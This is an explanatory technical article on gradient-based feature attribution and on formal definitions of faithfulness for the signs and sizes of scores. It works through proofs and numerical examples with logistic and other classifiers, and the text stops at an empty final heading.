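# Gradient-based attribution and the sign of partial derivatives: when gradient scores are faithful

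## Classifiers, partial derivatives and gradient scores

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to explain what a machine-learning model does with a particular input. The derivatives measure how fast the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. The simplest method, gradient scoring, gives each input feature a score equal to the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Suppose a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant has a 73 per cent chance of repaying. Gradient scoring might give her income a positive score and her debts a negative one. She would probably look at the signs before the sizes, and take them to mean that more income would raise the estimate and more debt would lower it.

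Whether the sign of such a score describes the model correctly depends on the shape of the model's output and on how large a change the applicant has in mind. The sign only has to match the model's behaviour, so a bank's gradient scores can be correct even if its model is quite wrong about who repays loans.

### A classifier with two features

Here, a *classifier* is a function that takes an input and gives each class a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. The user can then choose the most probable class or set a different threshold. The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_k), one for each feature. We assume the features are continuous, meaning that each can take any value in some range, like blood pressure but unlike number of children. C(x) is the probability of the class being explained.

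A classifier with two features, a and b, is enough to show everything that follows:

p = σ(2a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The *logistic function* σ turns any number z into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. It always increases, steeply near z = 0 and more slowly further away. A classifier that applies σ to a weighted sum of its features is a *logistic regression*. The weights here are 2 and −1, so at the input a = b = 1 the sum is 1 and p = σ(1) = 0.731.

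If a rises from 1 to 1.01 and b stays fixed, the probability p rises from 0.7311 to 0.7350, or about 0.39 per unit of a. As the step gets smaller, this ratio approaches 0.393, the *partial derivative* of p with respect to a, which is the rate at which p changes when only a changes. We can calculate it directly using the derivative of σ, which is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 1 this equals 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Multiplying by each feature's weight gives 0.393 for a and −0.197 for b. The *gradient* is the list of all the partial derivatives, here (0.393, −0.197).

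The plus sign on a means that, starting from a = b = 1, raising a slightly with b held fixed increases the probability, and lowering a slightly decreases it. For b, with a held fixed, the directions are reversed. These signs may not predict the effect of changing both features at once. If a rises by 0.1 while b rises by 0.2, then 2a − b is still 1 and the probability does not change, although neither score is zero.

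The two derivatives also combine into a forecast for small changes in both features at once. If a changes by h and b by k, then

p ≈ 0.731 + 0.393h − 0.197k.

A function is *differentiable* at a point if a linear forecast of this kind is good there, in an exact sense: the error has to shrink faster than the step. With b fixed and h = 0.1, the forecast misses the true probability by about 0.0019. With h = 0.01 it misses by about 0.000018, so a step ten times smaller gives an error roughly a hundred times smaller. In general notation, C is differentiable at x if there is a vector g such that

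C(x + h) = C(x) + g·h + e(h), with e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0,

where h is now a list of changes, one per feature, and ‖h‖ is its length. The vector g is then the gradient. Logistic regression passes this test everywhere. A decision tree does not, because its output is a staircase, flat on each step and with a jump between one step and the next.

In the example, raising a never lowers p, whatever the value of b, and raising b never raises p, whatever the value of a. A classifier is *monotonic* if, for each feature, increasing it either never lowers the output or never raises it, whatever the values of the other features. Logistic regression is always monotonic. Its partial derivative for feature i is the weight wᵢ times the derivative of σ, which is positive everywhere, so the score has the same sign as the weight at every input. The size of the score does change with the input. At a = 3, b =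 1, the score of a has dropped from 0.393 to 0.013 because σ is nearly flat there, but it is still positive. Many sensible classifiers are not monotonic. For example, if a model predicts higher health risk for both underweight and overweight patients, its output must fall and then rise as body weight increases.

### From derivatives to explanations

An *attribution method* is a rule that gives each feature of an input a number meant to show its influence on the output. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) calls the rule gradient scoring when that number is the partial derivative of the class probability with respect to the feature. Other rules include SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and the definition doesn't favour any one rule, because "influence" can mean several things. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,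 2024) describes the difficulty as having one unknown score per feature but only one prediction to determine them all. The advantage of the derivative is that its meaning is already defined, so anyone can check a gradient score by changing the feature slightly and running the model again.

Using the gradient to explain individual predictions goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). Most methods of the time ranked features by their usefulness over a whole data set, and according to the paper, decision trees were the only classifiers that could explain a single decision. Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector" for one data point. They noted that the sign of each entry indicates whether the prediction would go up or down when the corresponding feature "is increased locally".

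Their small examples show why a score has to be specific to one input. Using a classic data set of iris flowers, they explained a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The classifier takes a vote among the nearest known flowers and has no useful derivative, so they differentiated a smooth approximation of it. An *Iris setosa* would be closer to versicolor if its petals were larger, and an *Iris virginica* if its petals were smaller, so no single sign for petal size is valid for every flower.

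The largest test, from drug discovery, was to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, using laboratory results for 6,512 compounds. Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by how often it contains each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth probabilistic model, on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient for each of the remaining 4,512. Chemists knew that some of these substructures, called toxicophores, tend to make a compound mutagenic and that others, called detoxicophores, counteract them. Nine of ten known toxicophores had mostly positive derivatives, and all five known detoxicophores had negative ones. The tenth toxicophore was rare in the data, so the model had few examples to learn from.

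This is encouraging, but the signs agree with the chemistry only if the model has learned the chemistry and the derivative describes the model, so a mismatch could come from a failure of either. Baehrens and colleagues also concluded that adding toxicophores to the test compounds would raise the predicted probability of mutagenicity, which goes beyond what they computed. Their derivatives describe the effect of very small changes in the counts, but a chemist can only add whole toxicophores.

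### How saliency maps lost the sign

Gradient scores became widely known through their use on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel. They used the raw score that the network computes before it forms probabilities, a choice that can affect the signs of the derivatives. As above, the score is approximately linear near the given image, so the derivatives act as weights. To draw the result as a *saliency map*, a picture in which influential pixels stand out, they kept only the absolute value of each derivative, discarding its sign. For pixels with three colour channels, they kept the largest of the three absolute values.

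Taking absolute values changes the example's gradient from (0.393, −0.197) to (0.393, 0.197). A reader can still see that a small change in a has twice the effect of an equal change in b, but can no longer see that the two effects have opposite signs. No later processing of the map can recover this information.

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to locate the object in the picture, and losing the sign of the derivative did little harm for that purpose. A pixel that matters to the score probably lies on or near the object whether its derivative is positive or negative. The team used the maps to draw boxes around objects without training the network on boxes. In a public localisation contest, the boxes were wrong for 46.4 per cent of test images, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning entry, which was trained for the task.

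*SmoothGrad* (2017) gave a second reason for dropping the sign. It introduced a way to clean up saliency maps by averaging them over noisy copies of the image. On photographs, absolute values "produced clearer pictures". The suggested explanation is that the sign depends on context. The derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, even though both are balls. Handwritten digits are always white in the standard data set, so their positive derivatives are informative without taking absolute values.

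This is not evidence that the signs were wrong. In the case of the dark ball, a negative derivative means that making those pixels slightly brighter would lower the score for "ball". That may be true of the network, but it is of little use to someone who wants to find the ball. A map's clarity is a matter of display and does not affect whether its signs are correct. Two other techniques for images, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, change more than the display. They discard negative signals on the way back through the network and so, as Wang and colleagues point out, cannot identify negative influence at all.

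### What gradients are used for now

Gradients are still practical because the machinery that computes derivatives for training a neural network can also score every feature in one backward pass, using about as much compute as running the model once or twice more. But the plain gradient is now used mostly as part of other methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the preferred methods for each kind of data, and the plain gradient is on none of the lists. For tabular data, the list consists of two versions of SHAP and LIME. For images, it includes Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a path, and Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives to weight a network's internal feature maps.

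Sarpong and Commey define saliency by two formulas, one with the absolute value and one without, because both are in use under that name. The choice matters when derivatives are averaged over noisy copies of an input. The average of signed derivatives is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so its signs still describe a definite function, whereas the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any such function. In their checklist for published studies, they therefore ask authors to state whether the attributions are signed or absolute.

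The survey treats attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, but another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that researchers have applied gradient methods to them. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the usual approach is to pick a single number that the model computes, such as the log-likelihood of one token (a word or piece of a word), and attribute it to the input tokens.

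Potyka and colleagues attribute the plain gradient's reputation for noisy scores to the discrete data used in language and vision, where words are present or absent and pixel values are whole numbers. They therefore think the method fell out of favor for the wrong reason, and they recommend it as the method of choice for continuous features and a differentiable classifier. They give two guarantees about the sign of a gradient score. If the classifier is differentiable, the sign is correct within some distance of the input. If the classifier is also monotonic, the sign is correct over the feature's whole range, with the other features held fixed.

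The logistic regression with weights 2 and −1 meets both conditions, but the mutation model of Baehrens and colleagues meets only the first. Among compounds containing an epoxide, a known toxicophore, the model's derivative with respect to the number of epoxides was positive for almost all non-steroids and just below zero for almost all steroids. This fits an established finding that steroids are immune to this toxicophore, but it also means the model is not monotonic in the number of epoxides. For such a model, the derivative's sign is guaranteed to give the direction of change only within some distance of each compound, and adding a whole epoxide may exceed that distance.

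## What it means for the sign of a score to be faithful

Both guarantees for gradient scoring concern signs that are "correct", either near the input or over a feature's whole range. Potyka and colleagues give two precise definitions of this property. They call it *qualitative faithfulness* because it concerns only the direction of a feature's effect, and they treat its size separately. Researchers also use "faithful" for several other properties, and a set of scores can have one without the others.

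### The two definitions

Let sᵢ(x) be the score that an attribution method gives feature i at the input x. Let C(x; xᵢ = t) be the output after feature i changes to the value t while every other feature keeps its value. The method is *locally faithful* to the classifier if, for every input x and every class, there is a distance ε > 0 such that these two conditions hold for every feature i and every value t ≠ xᵢ closer to xᵢ than ε:

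- if sᵢ(x) > 0, then C(x; xᵢ = t) is higher than C(x) when t > xᵢ, and lower when t < xᵢ;
- if sᵢ(x) < 0, then C(x; xᵢ = t) is lower than C(x) when t > xᵢ, and higher when t < xᵢ.

Under Definition 1, the method is *globally faithful* if the conditions hold for every value the feature can take. Under Definition 2, a locally faithful method is also *strongly faithful* if, whenever sᵢ(x) = 0, the output stays exactly at C(x) for every t within some distance of xᵢ. The global version requires this for every value t the feature can take.

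Gradient scoring meets all of these conditions for the logistic regression with weights 2 and −1. A third feature with weight 0 would correctly get a score of zero, since changing it would never change the output.

In the local definition, ε can depend on x, so the permitted distance may differ from one input to the next. Potyka and colleagues show why it must, using the classifier C(x) = σ(x²), a simple anomaly detector. Its one feature is the deviation of a measurement from its normal value, and a large deviation in either direction raises the output. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.562, and a negative score is right for any change smaller than 1, because the output returns to 0.562 only at x = 0.5. At x = −0.05 a negative score is right only for changes smaller than 0.1. The distance shrinks to 0 as the input approaches 0, so no single ε works for all negative inputs. The definition therefore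 guarantees that some distance exists but does not specify its size, which could be too small to matter.

Local faithfulness compares each new output only with the output at the original input. At x = −0.5, the output is 0.562. Moving to 0.2 gives 0.510, and moving to 0.4 gives 0.540. The output rises between 0.2 and 0.4, but it is below 0.562 at both points, so the negative score still passes. Local faithfulness is therefore weaker than Potyka and colleagues' informal description of it, which requires the classifier to be increasing or decreasing in the feature. The weaker condition is arguably what a user needs, since she wants to know whether a change would leave her better off than she is now.

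The conditions also cover changes to only one feature at a time, so even globally faithful signs do not determine the effect of changing two at once.

### Other properties called faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They found no consistent formal definition of this in the literature. Definition 1 is narrower because it refers only to outputs, so if two networks compute the same function by different internal steps, the same scores are faithful to both. This lets anyone who can run the model look for violations. A model's reasoning is harder to examine, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers rely on proxies for it, each with its own assumptions.

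LIME and similar methods fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs around the input and use its coefficients as scores. One common proxy for the faithfulness of these scores is how well the simple model predicts the classifier's outputs.

Potyka and colleagues object with an example from credit scoring. Suppose credit scores depend closely on income, and most people from one ethnic group in the data have low incomes. A classifier may then learn to give everyone in the group a low score. A substitute model could reproduce the classifier's outputs well from income alone, and the explanation would make the classifier look unbiased.

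Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the group, and 95 of those 100 have low incomes. The classifier refuses everyone in the group and everyone else with a low income, and it accepts the rest. A substitute that ignores ethnicity and refuses only applicants with low incomes agrees with the classifier on 995 of the 1,000. The other five are the group's members with high incomes, whom the classifier refuses because of their ethnicity. Changing only their ethnicity would reveal this, but the five disagreements barely lower the substitute's overall accuracy. According to Potyka and colleagues, drawing the test cases from the real data distribution makes the problem worse, presumably because such applicants are rare there.

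Other tests of faithfulness delete features. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the output after deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest, and *sufficiency* is the drop after deleting everything else. For a numerical feature, deletion usually means replacing its value with a baseline such as 0. This can reverse the sign even for a very simple classifier. For example, σ(x) is 0.378 at x = −0.5. Replacing −0.5 with 0 raises the output to 0.5, so the feature's contribution is negative under a deletion test. But raising the feature always raises the output, so the faithful sign under Definition 1 is positive. Both signs are correct, because the deletion test measures the effect of having −0.5 instead of 0, while Definition 1 concerns the effect of raising the feature.

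Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey warn that a drop in the output may then reflect how unusual the input is rather than how important the feature is. One remedy is to retrain the model without the deleted features, but retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different model from the one being explained.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing it from faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model made it, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. If people perform better with the explanations, that does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when the model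 is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### An unsettled definition

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined any objective for their explanations. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched theirs on 88 per cent of the 25 they checked by hand. The percentages are therefore approximate, but a few misread papers could not explain so wide a gap.

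Existing criteria can also contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four on-off features. Its output is 20 when all four are on, and switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three explanations of the same output:

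- (12, 3, 2, 1) is best on *infidelity*, the average squared error when the scores are used to forecast changes in the output. Here the forecasts are exact.
- (2, 4, 3, 1) is best on sufficiency. Keeping only its two top features leaves an output of 7, against 1 and 6 for the other explanations.
- (2, 1, 4, 3) is best on comprehensiveness. Deleting its two top features lowers the output by 19, against 14 and 15.

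The model's output never falls when a feature switches on, so non-monotonic behaviour is not the cause. All three explanations also have the right signs, because every score is positive and switching off any one feature lowers the output. The criteria differ on the sizes and order of the scores, so a test of signs alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of scores can be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features or a selection of the most important ones, and its accuracy depends on which of these it is meant to be. Definition 1 treats the scores as a forecast of the direction of each feature's effect. It is also stricter about exceptions than the eight existing criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. Seven of those average over their comparisons and one computes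 a correlation, whereas scores fail Definition 1 if even one comparison within the permitted distance is wrong.

Their proof shows that reversals are possible, not that they are common. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 evaluation metrics to 13 attribution methods for models that read documents, and found that several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately to strongly. They judged two metrics unreliable, including a version of infidelity. The metrics that agree could still share a mistake. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) therefore proposes testing the metrics themselves on pairs of explanations where the more faithful one is already known, and counting how often each metric scores that one higher.

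Definition 1 conflicts with some of the other requirements. Jacovi and Goldberg report that many tests assume similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. For σ(x²), the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 have the same output, 0.502, but raising the feature slightly lowers the output at −0.1 and raises it at 0.1, so the correct signs are opposite. Potyka and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that scores should be stable only where the classifier is.

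A different objection is that faithfulness to the model is the wrong goal. *Feature salience* (2026) criticises faithfulness metrics for rewarding scores on *suppressors*, features that carry no information about the outcome but help the model cancel noise in other features. In the classifier σ(2a − b), suppose a is a noisy measurement and b is exactly twice the noise. Subtracting b then removes the noise from 2a, so the model needs b even though b alone is useless for predicting the outcome. The negative score for b is faithful because raising b lowers the output. It would mislead someone who wanted to know which features are related to the outcome, but Definition 1 does not address that question.

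### Four functions and a score of zero

Four single-feature classifiers are enough to test the definitions. The table gives the derivative at two inputs and the score signs that would satisfy them there, using the local version of strong faithfulness.

| Output C(x) | Input x | Gradient score | Locally faithful signs | Strongly faithful signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 0 | 0.250 | + or 0 | + |
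| σ(x) | −0.5 | 0.235 | + or 0 | + |
| σ(x²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| σ(x²) | −0.5 | −0.246 | − or 0 | − |
| σ(x³) | 0 | 0 | + or 0 | + |
| σ(x³) | −0.5 | 0.187 | + or 0 | + |
| constant | 0 or −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 0, σ(x²) rises in both directions, so a positive score is wrong about decreases in the feature and a negative score is wrong about increases. A score of zero is not strongly faithful either, because the output does change. The function σ(x³) has a zero derivative at x = 0, but its output rises through that point, from 0.49975 at −0.1 to 0.50025 at 0.1, so a positive score would be correct. For a constant output, both non-zero signs fail because Definition 1 requires a strict rise or fall.

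Requiring global faithfulness instead of local faithfulness changes only one row of the table's local faithfulness column, the row for σ(x²) at −0.5. A negative score is not globally faithful there, because moving the feature from −0.5 to 1 raises the output from 0.562 to 0.731, so zero is the only globally faithful score.

A score of zero is locally faithful in every row because both conditions in Definition 1 apply only to non-zero scores. A method that gives every feature of every input a score of zero therefore satisfies Definition 1, locally and globally, for any classifier. Potyka and colleagues do not discuss this method, but this result follows from their definition.

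Because of the loophole, two of their statements need qualifying. They conclude that no method can be globally faithful to σ(x²), but the all-zero method is, and it is the only one. They also describe every locally faithful method as qualitatively equivalent to gradient scoring, but they prove only that a faithful score and the derivative never have opposite signs. The all-zero method also meets this condition, even though its scores give the user no information.

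A method that reports some effects correctly and leaves out others, as in the credit example, is a more realistic worry than one that scores everything zero. Ethnicity is not a continuous feature, but a classifier could use a continuous proxy, such as the group's share of the population in the applicant's postcode. Suppose the output rises with income and falls with this share. An explanation that gives income a positive score and the share a score of zero satisfies Definition 1, although it hides the effect the example was meant to expose.

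United States law treats such an omission as a failure. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons, and under the official guidance cited by Shanklin and colleagues, it may not omit any of them. The rule is partly meant to discourage discrimination, which would not work if a lender could give an innocuous reason and omit one based on a protected characteristic.

Under strong faithfulness, a feature can score zero only if changing it does not change the output. The postcode feature's score of zero breaks this rule, and the all-zero method fails for every classifier whose output is not constant. However, some classifiers then have no faithful method. For σ(x²) at x = 0, positive, negative and zero scores all fail. The same happens for a patient whose weight is exactly where a model predicts the lowest health risk, because any change in weight would raise the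 predicted risk and no sign can express that. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that non-monotonic classifiers can make strong faithfulness impossible, but they keep the definition because it is desirable for monotonic ones.

A milder rule would allow a score of zero only where neither a positive nor a negative score would be locally faithful. It would still reject the all-zero method for σ(x) and the zero for the postcode feature, but it would accept a zero for the patient at the lowest risk. Gradient scoring fails even this rule, because it gives σ(x³) a score of zero at x = 0, where a positive score would be locally faithful. It also gives zero to σ(x²) at that point and to a constant, so a user who sees only the zero cannot tell whether raising the feature slightly would change the output.

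## Why the sign of the derivative is right close to the input

A user can tell from a positive or negative gradient score, but not from a zero, whether a small enough change would raise or lower the output. Potyka and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1, which states that gradient scoring is locally faithful to every differentiable classifier. Proposition 3 is a partial converse about the signs that other locally faithful methods can give. Propositions 4 and 5 concern the size of the scores, and Proposition 5 is true only with a restriction.

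### The proof for signs

Fix an input x and a class. For feature i, the *difference quotient* Q(h) is the change in the output divided by the change h in the feature, while the other features keep their values:

Q(h) = [C(x; xᵢ = xᵢ + h) − C(x)] / h, for h ≠ 0.

The partial derivative is the limit of Q(h) as h shrinks to 0. Call it D and suppose that it is positive.

1. Because Q(h) approaches D, there is a distance εᵢ > 0 such that Q(h) differs from D by less than D/2 whenever 0 < |h| < εᵢ. This is part of what "limit" means.
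2. For all these h, Q(h) is greater than D/2 and therefore positive.
3. A fraction is positive only if its numerator and denominator have the same sign. The output is therefore higher than C(x) when h > 0 and lower when h < 0, as Definition 1 requires for a positive score.
4. The distance εᵢ may differ from feature to feature. Let ε be the smallest of them. The smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so within ε of the input every non-zero score has the right sign.

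If D is negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed. If D is zero, the score is zero and local faithfulness does not constrain it.

The anomaly detector σ(x²) shows the proof at work. At x = −0.5 its derivative is −0.246.

| New value of x | Output | Difference quotient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.589 | −0.269 |
| −0.4 | 0.540 | −0.223 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.124 |
| 0.4 | 0.540 | −0.025 |
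| 0.6 | 0.589 | +0.024 |

For small changes the quotient is close to −0.246, and the sign stays right until the quotient reaches 0. Step 1 uses a stricter limit of half the derivative, −0.123, which the quotient reaches just past x = 0. The proof therefore guarantees the sign only for changes up to about 0.5, although it is right for any change smaller than 1.

### An output can be higher nearby without increasing

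It is tempting to read a positive derivative as "the output is increasing around here". University of Oslo's *Calculus and counterexamples*, a set of lecture slides, tests that reading with the function

f(x) = x + 2x² sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0.

Its difference quotient at 0 is f(x)/x = 1 + 2x sin(1/x). A sine is never outside the range from −1 to 1, so the quotient lies between 1 − 2|x| and 1 + 2|x|, and its limit, the derivative at 0, is 1. Away from 0, the derivative is

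f′(x) = 1 + 4x sin(1/x) − 2 cos(1/x).

At the points x = 1/(2π), 1/(4π), 1/(6π) and so on, the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the derivative is −1. These points get arbitrarily close to 0, so every interval around 0 contains stretches where f decreases. There is therefore no interval around 0 on which f is increasing.

Proposition 1 still holds because it only compares f(x) with f(0). For 0 < |x| < 1/2, the quotient is at least 1 − 2|x|, which is positive, so f is above f(0) to the right of 0 and below it to the left. For example, f(0.15) is 0.167 and f(0.17) is 0.147. Both are above f(0) = 0, consistent with the positive score, although f(0.17) is lower than f(0.15). Applying σ to f gives a classifier with the same behaviour, because σ is increasing. A person starting at 0 would gain by moving to either 0.15 or 0.17, but would lose by moving from 0.15 to 0.17.

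*A function whose derivative at 0 is one*, a short note with a similar counterexample, also gives the condition that rules out such cases. If the derivative is positive at x and varies continuously, it is positive on an interval around x, and the function increases throughout that interval. Differentiability alone does not guarantee this. The derivative of f exists at 0 but is not continuous there, since it keeps swinging between roughly −1 and 3 near 0. Neural networks built entirely from smooth functions have continuous derivatives, so near any input where the score is not zero, its sign correctly shows whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output.

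### What a zero derivative leaves open

The proof fails at its first step when D is zero, because a value of Q(h) close to 0 can be positive, negative or zero. At x = 0, Q(h) is close to h/4 for σ(x²), so it changes sign with h. For σ(x³) it is close to h²/4, which is positive on both sides of 0, and for a constant function it is always 0.

The textbook chapter *Differentiable Functions*, from UC Davis, includes the classical proof that a differentiable function's derivative is zero at any local maximum or minimum that is not at an endpoint of its domain. So if a patient's weight has a non-zero score, and is not at such an endpoint, her predicted risk is not at a local minimum with respect to weight. A zero derivative does not guarantee a maximum or minimum, though. University of Notre Dame's *Applications of the derivative* gives the example of x³, which has a derivative of zero at x = 0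 but no maximum or minimum there.

When the derivative is zero, a user can often resolve the ambiguity by computing it slightly to each side. Di Biagio, in *The first derivative test and the classification of stationary points*, considers a point where the derivative is zero but is non-zero everywhere else nearby. The derivative either changes sign across that point or has the same sign on both sides. For σ(x²), the derivative goes from −0.05 at x = −0.1 to 0.05 at x = 0.1, and this change from negative to positive means that x = 0 is a minimum. For σ(x³), the derivative is 0.0075 at both points, so the output rises through x = 0. If the derivative is zero at both points, the output may be flat, but checking two points isn't enough to prove that.

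The test can fail if the derivative has other zeros arbitrarily close by. The Oslo slides give the example x²(2 + sin(1/x)), with the value 0 at x = 0. The factor in brackets is at least 1, so the function has a minimum at 0, but its derivative changes sign infinitely often near 0 on both sides.

Some zeros come from rounding. In the logistic regression σ(2a − b), at a = 10 and b = 1, the probability is about six billionths below 1. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds it to exactly 1. The formula σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) then gives 0, so both features score zero, although the true derivative is positive for a and negative for b.

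### Other faithful methods and the derivative

Proposition 1 does not rule out another locally faithful method giving a feature the opposite sign, but according to Proposition 3, this cannot happen if the classifier is differentiable.

Suppose a locally faithful method gives feature i a positive score. By Definition 1, every small enough increase in the feature raises the output and every small enough decrease lowers it, so Q(h) is positive in both cases. A limit of positive numbers cannot be negative, so the derivative is at least 0. By the same argument, if the score is negative, the derivative is at most 0.

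However, positive numbers can have a limit of 0, as the quotient h²/4 does when h approaches 0. Potyka and colleagues introduce the proposition by saying that a locally faithful score has the same sign as the derivative. The signs differ for a score of +1 for σ(x³) at x = 0, where the derivative is 0, and for the all-zero method wherever the derivative is not 0.

Together, the two propositions imply that where the derivative is not zero, a non-zero score is locally faithful exactly when it has the derivative's sign. Strong faithfulness also requires the score to be non-zero there, because every small step changes the output.

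Proposition 3 also lets us show that a method is not locally faithful by finding just one input where its score and the derivative have opposite signs. The deletion test fails for σ(x) at x = −0.5, where it gives a negative contribution but the derivative is positive.

### From the sign to the size

A sign alone cannot tell a user whether to work on her income or her debts first. Definition 4, *quantitative faithfulness*, requires the scores to forecast how much the output will change. For every input x, the list of scores s has to satisfy

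C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s + e_s(h), with e_s(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

Here h·s is the sum of each change multiplied by its score, and e_s(h) is the error of the forecast. The error must shrink faster than the change itself. If it only had to shrink, any scores would meet the requirement, including all zeros, because a small change in the input of a differentiable classifier changes the output only slightly.

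Proposition 4 states that for a differentiable classifier only the gradient is quantitatively faithful. That the gradient qualifies is immediate from the definition of differentiability. To see that nothing else does, suppose some list s satisfies the condition, and change only feature i, by an amount t. Subtracting C(x) from both sides and dividing by t gives

Q(t) = sᵢ + e_s/t.

As t approaches zero, the left side approaches the partial derivative and the error term on the right goes to zero. The score sᵢ must therefore equal the partial derivative, and the same holds for every other feature.

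In the logistic regression at a = b = 1, the derivative for a is 0.393. Suppose a method gives 0.4 instead. When a rises by 0.001, the change in output predicted from the derivative is off by about 0.0000002, while the change predicted from 0.4 is off by about 0.000007. Even for smaller steps, the error from using 0.4 stays near 0.0068 per unit change in a.

Definition 4 covers changes to several features at once, and this is where differentiability matters. The proof of Proposition 1 used only the partial derivatives at x, and those can exist without the classifier being differentiable. Consider

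C(a, b) = σ(a + b − 3√|ab|)

at a = b = 0, where the output is 0.5. Raising either feature alone to 0.1 gives 0.525, and both partial derivatives are 0.25. Raising both to 0.1 gives 0.475. The two positive signs are each correct, but the joint change lowers the output, and it does so however small the two equal increases are. A differentiable classifier cannot behave in this way. If h·g is positive, where g is the gradient, then a small enough step in the direction of h must raise the output, by the same reasoning as in Proposition 1.

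### Whether Definition 4 assumes its conclusion

An obvious objection to Proposition 4 is that it is trivially true, because Definition 4 only restates the definition of a derivative. The UC Davis chapter proves that, for functions of one variable, this condition on the error is equivalent to differentiability and that only one slope satisfies it. The chapter also notes that the condition can serve as the definition of the derivative. Potyka and colleagues define differentiability in the same terms and acknowledge that gradient scores meet Definition 4 "by definition".

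The objection is correct about the mathematics. The proposition cannot persuade someone who wants scores for another purpose, such as dividing up the difference between an applicant's output and the average applicant's. Potyka and colleagues concede that what scores should represent is a philosophical question. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) answered it differently in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposing two measures of faithfulness that depend on the distribution of the test data. The gradient at x depends only on the classifier's outputs around x, so it would stay the same if the classifier were applied to a completely different population.

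Proposition 4 is still useful to someone who has decided to use scores to forecast small changes. Only one list of scores is correct for that purpose, so a method that gives a different list needs some other justification.

Choosing forecasts can also mean giving up strong faithfulness. At x = 0, quantitative faithfulness requires the score for σ(x³) to be 0, while strong faithfulness requires it to be positive. No attribution method can therefore be both quantitatively and strongly faithful to this classifier, even though the classifier is differentiable and monotonic.

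### When another forecast is as good

Proposition 5 claims that the gradient's forecast is more accurate than that of any other list of scores when the changes are small enough. Let g be the gradient and s another list. Both forecasts concern the same output, so C(x) + h·g + e_g(h) equals C(x) + h·s + e_s(h), and therefore

e_s(h) = e_g(h) + h·(g − s).

As the step h shrinks in a fixed direction, h·(g − s) shrinks in proportion to it, whereas e_g(h) shrinks faster. If h·(g − s) is not zero in this direction, it eventually outweighs e_g(h), and the gradient's forecast has the smaller error. If h·(g − s) is zero, the two forecasts have equal errors at every step size.

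Another method can easily tie with the gradient on some changes to the input. At a = b = 1, the gradient of the logistic regression is (0.393, −0.197). A method that gives (0.393, 0) ignores b, but it predicts the effect of changing a alone exactly as well as the gradient does. With k features, the ties fill a flat set of k − 1 dimensions through the input, which is a line when k = 2.

Even outside the tied directions, no single distance around the input makes the gradient the better forecast for every change. The step size below which the gradient is more accurate depends on the direction. Suppose a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 0.01. The output rises by 0.0392. The gradient gives a forecast of 0.0413, while the scores that ignore b give a much closer one, 0.0393. Ignoring b introduces an error that happens to cancel most of the error from the curvature of σ. The same happens for smaller changes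 in which the fall in b is the square of the rise in a, such as when a rises by 0.01 and b falls by 0.0001.

Two corrected versions are true. First, along any fixed direction where h·(g − s) is not zero, the gradient has a smaller error than s when the step is short enough. Second, among all changes of a given small length, the gradient's largest error is smaller than that of s. The second is the better argument for gradient scores when nobody knows in advance which features a user will change.

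All of this concerns small changes. If a rises by a full unit, from 1 to 2, extrapolating from the gradient gives an impossible probability of 1.124, while the true value is 0.953. The gradient still has the right sign, but it greatly overestimates the increase.

### Units and rankings

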